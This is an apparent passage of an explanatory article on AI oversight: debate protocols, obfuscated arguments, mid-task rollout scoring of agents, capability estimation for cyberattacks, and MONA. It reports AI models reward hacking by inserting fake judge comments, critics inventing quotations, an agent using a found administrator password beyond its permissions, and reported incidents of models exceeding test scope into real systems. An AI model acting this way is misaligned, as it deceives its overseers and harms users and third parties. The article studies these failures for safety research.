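Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, while the second counts as true in formal logic. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim with two more in the same way. Each level doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false, so seven levels give 128 claims and 20 levels give about a million.

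This is why the score in the example may stop changing. If the opponent can only guess and has one challenge, it finds the flaw among 100 claims 1% of the time, and the false argument wins 99% of debates. More training helps only if there is a feasible way to find the flaw. Without one, no opponent a developer can train will bring the argument's win rate down to 0, even though that is still its value under unlimited play.

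Factoring is a clear example. Fast tests can show that a very large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false, but to identify a false one, the opponent would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for numbers this large.

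The judge can't solve the problem by rejecting every argument that the opponent calls flawed. Barnes and Christiano point out that a long, valid argument can look the same to the judge as a flawed one. In both cases, one debater says that the argument is probably sound, the other says that there is an error somewhere, and every claim the judge checks turns out to be true. The judge must therefore either let some flawed arguments win or reject some valid ones. They conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify.

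### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols for debaters with limited computing power. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments stays fixed however much computation the problem takes.

The drawback is that the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. If a flawed argument has 100 steps and the opponent can check each one, the opponent can find the false one every time and show it to the judge, so the flawed argument's win rate falls to 0. But a complete argument may be far too long to write. For a large piece of software, it would have to explain how and why every part of the code works.

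*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) pursues the same kind of efficiency with a single model checked by a verifier. Because this method has no opponent, it doesn't depend on an opponent's skill.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes the argument. (Her role differs from that of the provers that score reasoning steps.) Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each of her claims is true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

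1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol draws a truth value for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the original claim would then be true.
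5. Alice's reward is the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier probability. The sign is reversed if she called his probability too high, and the reward is zero if she called it about right. Bob gets the opposite reward.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn from Bob's first probability. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest Alice can make up for earlier losses when the human judges.

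Suppose Alice presents the argument with one false claim among 100, and neither debater can tell which claim is false. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each claim a probability of 99%, and says that exactly one claim is false. These judgments are consistent with each other, so Alice gains nothing in the first round. As far as she can tell, any claim she then picks has a 99% chance of being true, so on average she gains nothing from her pick either.

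A dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities for an argument whose 100 claims are all true. An honest Alice could pick any claim, say that 99% is too low, and gain only 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's truth value is wrong with a probability of at most ε, and the errors can be related in any way. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε:

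P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

The argument with 100 necessary claims has a ρ of 100. If each claim is wrong 1% of the time and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion always fails.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. Errors must affect a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favorable ones, to overturn the majority. ρ is therefore 4, however many studies there are. To deny the conclusion with certainty, Bob would have to give the favorable studies an average probability of 75% or lower. An honest Alice could then pick one of those studies and gain at least 0.25.

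The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the depth of the decomposition:

- If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob.
- For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to P(Alice answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. A smaller η requires more computation from Bob.

With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 2, an honest Alice can earn 1/64. If the developer sees her earn that much against a Bob good enough to make η equal to 1/640, her answers must be correct at least 90% of the time. Her score depends on the opponent, but here it also gives a lower limit on how often she is right.

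This works only if training finds such a Bob. The theorem shows that one exists and that his computation is a limited multiple of Alice's, but a poorly trained Bob might let a dishonest Alice earn as much as an honest one. The bound on Bob's computation also includes the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 100, so Alice has to split her argument into only a few parts at a time.

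The protocol also rejects true conclusions if Alice can't find a stable argument for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because they can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which the version of July 2026 corrects.)

There is little practical evidence so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play both roles on reading questions. Bob's probabilities didn't steadily improve, and Alice barely changed from the untrained model. The results show how hard the game is for small models to learn, but not whether it stops obfuscation, because Guan and Hou didn't test obfuscated arguments.

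### Winning with probabilities

Prover-estimator debate bases rewards on the size of an error instead of just naming a winner. Barnes and Christiano had already found a reason to do this. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge later learns whether the claim is true and picks the debater who gave the correct answer the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

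They replaced wins with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability assigned to what turned out to be true. Under this rule, the honest debater averages −0.098. The dishonest one wins almost every time but averages −0.184, because the rule penalizes the rare mistake so heavily.

### Debates that inform a judge

Early experiments tested whether stronger debaters made judges more accurate. Researchers measured a debater's strength by its win rate against other models or earlier versions of itself.

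The results were best when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models debated questions about short stories that the judge could see only through quotations. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, but not as the models got stronger in consultancy, where one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Khan and colleagues had found a similar pattern earlier that year, but their judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look especially bad.

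When the judge could see all the information, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. This finding comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), as summarized by Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Stronger debaters may therefore have helped in the story experiments mainly by finding better quotations.

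Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who sees the whole problem. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The last column shows how much debate improved the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong answers, compared with consultancy.

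| Debater | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

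Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A stronger debater alone wasn't enough. In the three critic-judge pairs where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. More rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues treat the conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

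Carro and colleagues tested human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, one true and one false, and each participant read one debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no improvement. Since one side was always true, the false side won whenever a judge answered incorrectly, which happened in 42% of the debates.

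Weaker AI judges benefited less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant. None of these judges' verdicts were used in training, so the experiment doesn't show what the debaters would have learned from them.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a judge's verdicts. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote solutions to competition maths problems, and a weaker model, Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were right. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the same Gemini model also learned to act as a critic and earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge never changed, and the researchers used the known answers only to measure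 the results.

| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

With a judge but no critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its rewards kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With debate, rewards rose less, the judge stayed about as accurate, and the solver kept most of its accuracy gains. Debate therefore produced better answers even though the solver won less often.

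Kenton and colleagues also had solvers and critics from different stages of training play each other. For about the first 40% of training, later solvers won more often against the same critic, and accuracy on new problems also rose. Win rates against a fixed critic thus tracked real progress during that period. The researchers saw no clear cycles of the kind that can occur when policies train against each other.

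The critic also learned to win, sometimes dishonestly. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. An instruction to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because the critic received more reward for attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made this judge more accurate and improved the final answers, although the solver also began using bold text and accusations.

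A dishonest critic doesn't necessarily stop the solver from improving. Suppose it exposes the error in 20% of wrong solutions, and can also bluff the judge into rejecting any solution, right or wrong, in a share b of debates:

- A right solution wins with probability 1 − b.
- A wrong solution wins with probability 0.8 · (1 − b).

Without bluffing, the solver wins 100% of debates when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. If b is 90%, it wins 10% and 8%. It then loses nearly every debate but still does better by being right, although the difference is only two points, so noise can hide it more easily. This may explain why the solver in Wells and colleagues (2026), a study Kenton and colleagues discuss, became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious criticism.

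The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same question in 2026 without changing any model's weights. For each of 28 problems, it sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and then favored the solutions most likely to win. On programming problems with no critic, this raised the win rate and lowered accuracy, while adding a critic had the opposite effect. On logic puzzles, selecting for wins improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On formal proofs, letting the solver reply to the critic raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy.

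Choosing the most effective critiques instead of typical ones made almost no difference to accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in early trials, where training against a fixed critic worked no better than using the judge alone. The two findings may be compatible, since choosing among 50 solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run does. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might start to matter once the solver has learned to exploit the ordinary one.

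## Agents: chances of success in the middle of a task

A debate or a maths solution is only text, so a developer can restart it from any line. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools, also changes files, databases and web pages. A rollout from the middle of its task has to start from a copy of everything as it was at that point. Developers who can make such copies can score an agent's action the same way as a line of algebra, by having a model continue from there several times and averaging the results.

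Suppose a company asks an agent for a sales report and tells it to use only its own account, which can't open one of the tables it needs. The agent can ask the table's owner for access, or it can use an administrator's password it found in an old script. It finishes on time in 50% of rollouts after asking, because the owner is often slow to answer, and in 90% after using the password. If the reward depends only on finishing the report on time, the policy values are 0.50 and 0.90, so training favors using the password even though only asking is sound.

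### Rollouts along an expert's path

An early method of this kind is IPR, which Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to imitate successful runs by GPT-4 in three simulated settings: an online shop, a database and a set of household chores. They kept a frozen copy of this model as a scorer and then improved the agent in rounds:

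1. The agent follows an expert run up to some step, picks its own next action and continues to the end.
2. The scorer finishes the task five times from the expert's action and five times from the agent's. The average final reward is the action's score.
3. If the agent's action scores lower by more than a set margin, and its run also ended with a lower reward than the expert's, the method records the two continuations as a pair.
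4. Training makes the agent more likely to produce the expert's continuation and less likely to produce its own.

The scores are therefore the frozen scorer's policy values, not those of the agent in training.

The average reward on test tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 60.6 after imitation alone, 66.4 with a method that compared only whole runs, and 69.4 with IPR. The last two figures come from each method's best round of training. On the shopping tasks, IPR reached 71.3 after four rounds and fell to 68.1 after a fifth. Xiong and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the drop.

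They also checked the scores on the shopping tasks against rules that other researchers had written to rate each page an agent visits. The rollouts and the rules agreed on the better action in up to 82% of pairs, and a larger scorer with 13 billion parameters agreed most often. Some disagreement is inevitable because averaging five rollouts gives an even rougher estimate than the eight completions usually used in maths.

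### Finding the steps that matter

Rollouts can also show where in a run the chance of success changes. In *ATLAS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) call a step critical if it has a large effect on the final result, and train agents to imitate only the critical steps of expert runs. As a test, they estimated the value of each expert action from five rollouts and marked a step as critical when the value changed by more than 0.1 from one step to the next.

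This rule is noisy. If each rollout earns either 0 or 1, an average of five can change only in jumps of 0.2, so a single different result is enough to pass the threshold. Even if the true chance of success is 50% both before and after a step, two independent estimates will differ about 75% of the time. In practice, Chen and colleagues often got estimates of 0 for the early steps and 1 for the later ones, so the rule picked out only the few steps in between.

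Rollouts from the middle of a run also take many actions. In a run of 25 steps, one rollout from every step takes up to 25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325 actions. For 2,000 runs, that is up to 650,000 actions, or 3.25 million with five rollouts from each step. In some of the environments, rollouts from the middle are impossible because each restart sets a random new goal.

The ATLAS method therefore uses no rollouts. GPT-4o reads each expert run and picks at most 30% of the steps, looking for plans, key observations, decisive actions and corrections of earlier mistakes. On the two tasks where the researchers compared this selection method with the value rule, the resulting agents did about equally well (78.9 against 78.6 on one, and 60.0 for both on the other).

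Agents trained on the steps GPT-4o chose averaged 65.9 on familiar kinds of tasks, compared with 60.5 for agents trained on every step and 59.9 for agents trained on a random 30% of steps. On unfamiliar tasks, agents trained on the random steps scored almost as well as those trained on the chosen ones, 38.0 against 38.4.

Whether a step is critical depends on the agent. Chen and colleagues say that critical steps are typically hard for the untrained model to produce, and a step that a model always gets right can't raise its chances much. A critical step may stop being critical after training.

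### Checking the action instead

Several newer methods avoid separate rollouts but still give scores that depend on the policy. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. IGPO rewards a step for raising the agent's probability of the right answer. GiGPO finds states that several attempts reached and compares the actions taken there.

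Xu and colleagues propose a policy-independent alternative. Their program searches the record of a run and extracts items that a fixed rule can check, such as a quotation, a numerical equation or a version of some code. It checks whether the quotation appears in the source, whether the equation holds or whether the code gives the recorded test results. It never samples a continuation or estimates the chance of success, and an item's score does not depend on whether the final answer is right.

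The reward for each step combines these checks with the final result:

reward = w · (final result, at the last step only) + (1 − w) · (checks passed at this step)

For the first 50 updates, the weight w is 1, so the agent learns only from final results. After that, the trainer draws a new random w between 0 and 1 for each problem.

The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter model did on questions that require combining facts from several documents. "Known evidence" means the checks compared the agent's evidence with passages that people had marked as relevant.

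| Training reward | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 46.8% |
| Known evidence only | 47.3% |
| Final answer only | 57.7% |
| Final answer and a language model's ratings of the steps | 58.3% |
| Final answer and rule-based checks | 60.2% |
| Final answer and known evidence | 61.4% |

Rewarding agents only for good evidence barely helped, since an agent can collect relevant passages and still draw the wrong conclusion. The same checks added 3.7 points when agents were also rewarded for the final answer. Using judgments of soundness and final results together therefore worked better here than using either alone, although the experiment measured only final answers, not how sound the agents' steps became.

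A fixed rule finds only the faults it was written to find. The maths version checks numerical equations, so it would probably miss the sign error in step B, which is in an algebraic equation. On problems with images, the language model's ratings worked slightly better than the rules (35.2% against 34.5%). Xu and colleagues suggest this was because their rules check where a cropped image came from but not whether the agent understood it. In the sales report example, a rule that compares every login with the task's list of permitted accounts would catch the password immediately, but only if someone had thought to write it.

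### Estimating rare successes from milestones

Evaluators also start agents in the middle of tasks to find out whether they could do something dangerous. If an agent completes a cyberattack once in 400 attempts, 100 full runs will show no success at all 78% of the time. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing such tasks into milestones. The evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

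P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2 | milestone 1) × …

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so its chance of completing the task is 1/400. Estimating that chance from 100 attempts at each milestone gives about a tenth of the variance of estimating it from 100 full runs, because in the full runs the agent attempts the second milestone only about five times.

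Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested how well this method predicts full runs. They used ten tasks in which each part depended on the one before, and made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, mostly with GPT-4o. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated the success rate.

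The estimates were too low because agents found routes that the milestones did not cover. If an agent completes a task by the planned route in 20% of runs and by some other route in another 10%, the milestones can measure only the 20%. Højmark and colleagues expect the gap to grow as tasks become more complex, since a fixed list of milestones will cover fewer of the possible solutions. For a dangerous task, underestimating the chance of success is worse than overestimating it.

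The result also depends on who did the earlier part of the task. The success rate at a milestone is a policy value from a particular starting state, and a state that a person prepared may be tidier than any the agent would reach alone. In one task, the agent passed the first milestone only seven times in 100, and its solutions were poor. When the researchers started the second milestone from a person's solution, the estimate for the whole task was 4.3%, although the agent completed only 1% of full runs. A human-prepared start can therefore make an estimate too high, even though missing routes make it too low.

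### Estimating success from expert help

For agents that can't pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues added help from an expert. At each step the agent writes several possible actions, and a program ranks them by how probable the agent considers them. The expert picks the first one that would make progress. If it is number i on the list, the evaluator multiplies the estimated chance of success by:

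1 / (i · (i + 1))

This gives a factor of 1/2 for the first action on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The factor can't exceed 1/2, even for a step that the agent almost never gets wrong, which can make the estimate far too low. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent takes a useful action 95% of the time at each, so it finishes unaided in 60% of runs. If the expert picks the first action every time, the method's estimate is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

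Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low for every task and had little relation to the true success rates. They explain that the method resembles importance sampling, a standard way to study rare events by making them more common and then correcting for the change. The right correction for an action is the probability that the agent would take it without help, divided by the probability that it occurs with the expert's help. The method instead uses the action's position on the list, which approximates that ratio poorly.

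They recommended that evaluators adopt established methods for rare events, and researchers have since developed such methods for language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects the estimate to account for the alteration. If the altered model seldom fails in a way that is fairly common for the original, the corrections become extremely large and the estimate unreliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a technique from particle physics that approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones.

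### What a record of failures can show

Sometimes an agent fails every attempt at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same record of failures can support very different conclusions, depending on how much progress an agent loses when it fails.

Suppose a task has k milestones, the agent passes each with a small probability p, and it can make B attempts in total, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs k successes in a row. If it keeps its progress, it needs k successes in any of its attempts. When success is rare, the chances are approximately:

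- Every failure erases all progress: B · pᵏ
- Failures erase nothing: (B · p)ᵏ / k!

An agent that faces four milestones, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each, has about a one in 10 billion chance of completing the task in at least one of 100 full attempts. If it can instead retry each milestone until it passes, with 100 attempts in total across the four, its chance of completing the task is about four in a million.

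Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a record of ten failures at each of four milestones. An agent that passed each milestone 8.8% of the time would have a 2.5% chance (0.912⁴⁰) of failing all 40 attempts, so an evaluator can't rule out that pass rate at 97.5% confidence. Such an agent's chance of four successes in a row is 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. If each failure erases the agent's progress, the evaluator can conclude that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, that limit falls to 10 attempts.

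Both limits assume there is no other route to the goal, which was false for most of the tasks that Højmark and colleagues tested. They also assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than it was in the test. This must hold whatever has happened earlier in the task, not just on average. Suppose an agent knows a certain trick in 10% of its campaigns, and it passes both milestones of a task when it knows the trick and neither when it doesn't. Its success rate at each milestone is 10%, but it completes the whole task in 10% of campaigns, not in 10% × 10% = 1%.

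### What evaluators report now

As agents have improved, evaluators have been able to count complete successes again. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

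The number of steps an agent completes measures its progress but doesn't predict whether it will finish. An evaluator can count steps without multiplying success rates or preparing starting states, but an agent that usually reaches step 18 might have a good chance of finishing or none at all, depending on step 19.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It plots the number of steps completed against the number of tokens (pieces of text) the agent has processed, because the result depends heavily on this token budget. Performance rose steadily each time the budget increased by the same factor, with no sign of leveling off. A success rate therefore describes a model together with its budget, and the same model with a larger budget is in effect a different policy.

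### Success by improper steps

An agent can also succeed by doing something it shouldn't. Suppose the company runs the sales report task 100 times. The agent asks for access in 40 runs and finishes 20 of them. In the other 60 runs, it uses the administrator's password and finishes 54. Its success rate is 74%, but it succeeds properly in only 20% of runs.

An evaluator should choose the figure that fits the question. To find out whether an agent could break into a database, the evaluator should count the improper successes, because an attacker wouldn't care about the rules. For the same reason, grading only the final answer gave the more relevant success rates in the milestone experiments. To decide whether to give the agent the reporting job, the company should count only the proper successes and also look at the improper failures. Neither success rate shows the six runs in which the agent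 used the password and still didn't finish.

A 2026 test by AISI shows why evaluators need both counts. AISI gave seven models cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks in 122 runs, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from the simulated network. In 9 of its 43 runs (21%), it took actions that went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. This figure is a judgment of soundness because it depends on the task's scope, not on whether the model got the data.

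Such judgments can be difficult when the agent has false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. If a model had no reason to doubt the instructions, its attack could have been sound given the information it had. But Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real.

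These cases were very rare, and Anthropic found them only by looking at what the models had done. A first scan of about 141,000 test records found three. After learning of a fourth, the company searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This review found no other cases as serious.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, rates incidents in a similar way. A chart in its June 2026 progress report has one axis for deceptiveness and another for overreach, which METR (2026) defines as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope. Rating an incident on either axis doesn't require predicting what the agent would do next.

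### When the risk of an action depends on the model

If an overseer judges an action's safety by forecasting harm, the judgment depends on the agent's policy, just as a forecast of success does. Suppose an agent logs in with the administrator's password, and an evaluator estimates the risk of that action by letting the agent continue many times. Serious harm follows in 2% of rollouts. When a more capable successor takes the same action in the same situation, serious harm follows in 40%, because the successor knows what else an administrator can do.

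Greater capability can also lower the risk. If the main danger were a clumsy agent accidentally deleting a table, the successor's score would probably be lower. The login breaks the same instruction in both cases.

This matters when the score is used for training. Suppose a finished report earns 1 and harm costs c. The average rewards are:

| Action | Today's model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for access | 0.50 | 0.50 |
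| Use the password | 0.90 − 0.02c | 0.90 − 0.40c |

With a penalty of 10, using the password earns 0.70 today, so training makes it more common. The same action would earn the successor −3.10. The penalty would have to be above 20 to discourage the current model, but only above 1 to discourage the successor. If a developer builds the successor by training today's model further, the successor will start with a habit that did little harm when the model learned it but is now dangerous. Further training on updated scores would discourage the habit, but only after the successor had used the password often enough for the harm to show up in the rollouts.

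The 2% forecast is still the right number for decisions about today's model. A company estimating the damage to expect this month should use it rather than the successor's figure. But a low score shouldn't be read as approval of the action.

A public assessment from October 2026 has the same structure on a larger scale. Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on behalf of METR that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of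 the report.

A verdict that rests on limited capabilities applies only to the models it was made for. If it had rested mainly on safeguards or good conduct, it might have carried over to a stronger model, at least in part. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

There are signs that the margin is shrinking. About two weeks after the first review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger from AI systems that speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

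### Should an agent begin what it will botch?

Philosophers have long debated whether people should take their own future failings into account when they decide what to do. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example in a 1986 paper, "Oughts, Options, and Actualism". Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, even though he could. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate review. Suppose the outcomes are worth the following:

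- He accepts and writes the review: 10
- He declines and someone else writes it: 6
- He accepts and nobody writes it: 0

According to actualism, which Jackson and Pargetter defend, he should compare what would actually happen after each choice. Accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 6, so he should decline. According to possibilism, he should do his part in the best course of action open to him. That course is to accept and write, so he should accept.

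The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations through their own faults. A diligent professor would have to accept, while Procrastinate may decline because he is lazy. In a more extreme case, actualism would oblige someone to commit a minor crime if they would otherwise commit a serious one, even though they could refrain from both. Possibilism faces the opposite objection, since it requires Procrastinate to accept, which will lead to the worst outcome.

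Douglas Portmore defends a position in between, called securitism, on which a person's obligations depend on the outcomes they can secure by what they decide and intend now. Procrastinate should accept if he could make himself write the review by forming a firm plan today, and decline if he would abandon any plan he made today. Securitism avoids some of the bad results of possibilism and doesn't excuse people who could easily bind themselves to do better. But it still excuses someone whose resolutions never last.

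Actualism resembles scoring an action by its policy value, because both assume that the agent will go on to act as it really would. Possibilism only partly resembles scoring by the optimal value, which assumes the best possible policy and so may include things the agent can't do. Procrastinate can write the review but chooses not to, whereas a possibilist wouldn't tell an agent to begin a task beyond its abilities.

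Suppose a company asks an agent to move its database to a new system. A completed move is worth 10, a half-finished move is worth −10, and leaving the job to an engineer is worth 4. The agent completes the move 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it gives up halfway, although it could have continued.

| Choice | Policy value | Value if the agent does the best it can |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 | 10 |
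| Leave it to the engineer | 4 | 4 |
| Make a backup and then begin, if giving up then costs only 1 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 | 10 |

In real use, the company should rely on the policy values and let the agent begin without a backup only if it completes more than 70% of its attempts. Securitism emphasizes options like the backup, which the agent can take now and which limits the damage whatever the agent does later. In training, where the database is a copy, an agent that always left the job to the engineer would never learn to finish it, as in the two-choice task where a learner stops going right.

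The objection that actualism excuses people too easily also applies to safety scores. Suppose that when the agent doesn't use the administrator's password, it later copies the entire customer database in 30% of rollouts, and that using the password leads to equally serious harm in only 2%. Using the password is then forecast to be safer, but only because of what the agent would otherwise do. Training on that forecast would reward using the password until later updates had removed the agent's tendency to copy the database. If actions were judged on soundness instead, both would be judged unsound from the start, because the agent could have asked for access and waited.

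## Judging an action before or after its outcome is known

An overseer can score an action after seeing a rollout of what follows it, or before any results are known. Two methods proposed in January 2025 take opposite approaches. In MONA, the overseer scores each action in advance, and later results don't affect the score. In RLHS, raters see a simulated result first, because people who judge too early may reward an AI for raising their hopes.

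### From approval to process supervision

MONA develops an idea Paul Christiano proposed in 2014, called "approval-directed agents". Arbital's *Approval directed agents* contrasts them with goal-directed machines, whose own objectives could come to shape the future. A goal-directed agent picks actions that lead to outcomes it rates highly, while an approval-directed agent, according to Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, picks the action its human operator would rate highest after thinking it over. Christiano argued that judging outcomes directly would, in principle, require an overseer who could evaluate the whole future.

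The research organization Ought (2022) made a similar case for supervising process instead of outcomes. One of its examples is an AI business adviser. A developer could train the adviser on business returns, which favors decisions that look good in hindsight. Or the developer could train it to imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance, and give the supervisor AI tools for examining them. A compromise is to let people judge the options in advance and use a predictor of long-term results only to break ties.

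Ought gives two reasons for supervising the process. Process supervision works for tasks where nobody can observe the outcome in time, such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions. It also gives an AI no outcome measure to game, which Ought expects to matter more as AI systems become more powerful.

The proposal is easy to misread because "process supervision" is also the usual name for scoring each step of a solution. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* reports that its author needed a 7,000-word comment thread to understand what the proposal's advocates meant. The proposal requires more than scoring each step, because training that adds up the scores still credits an early step with everything that comes later, including the reward for deceiving a later check.

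### The MONA objective

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. It is multi-step if at least two of the steps are needed and neither is enough alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step t to maximize the policy value:

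r(s_t, a_t) + E[r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + r(s_T, a_T)], if the learner acts from then on

MONA replaces everything after the first term with a judgment by the overseer:

r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)

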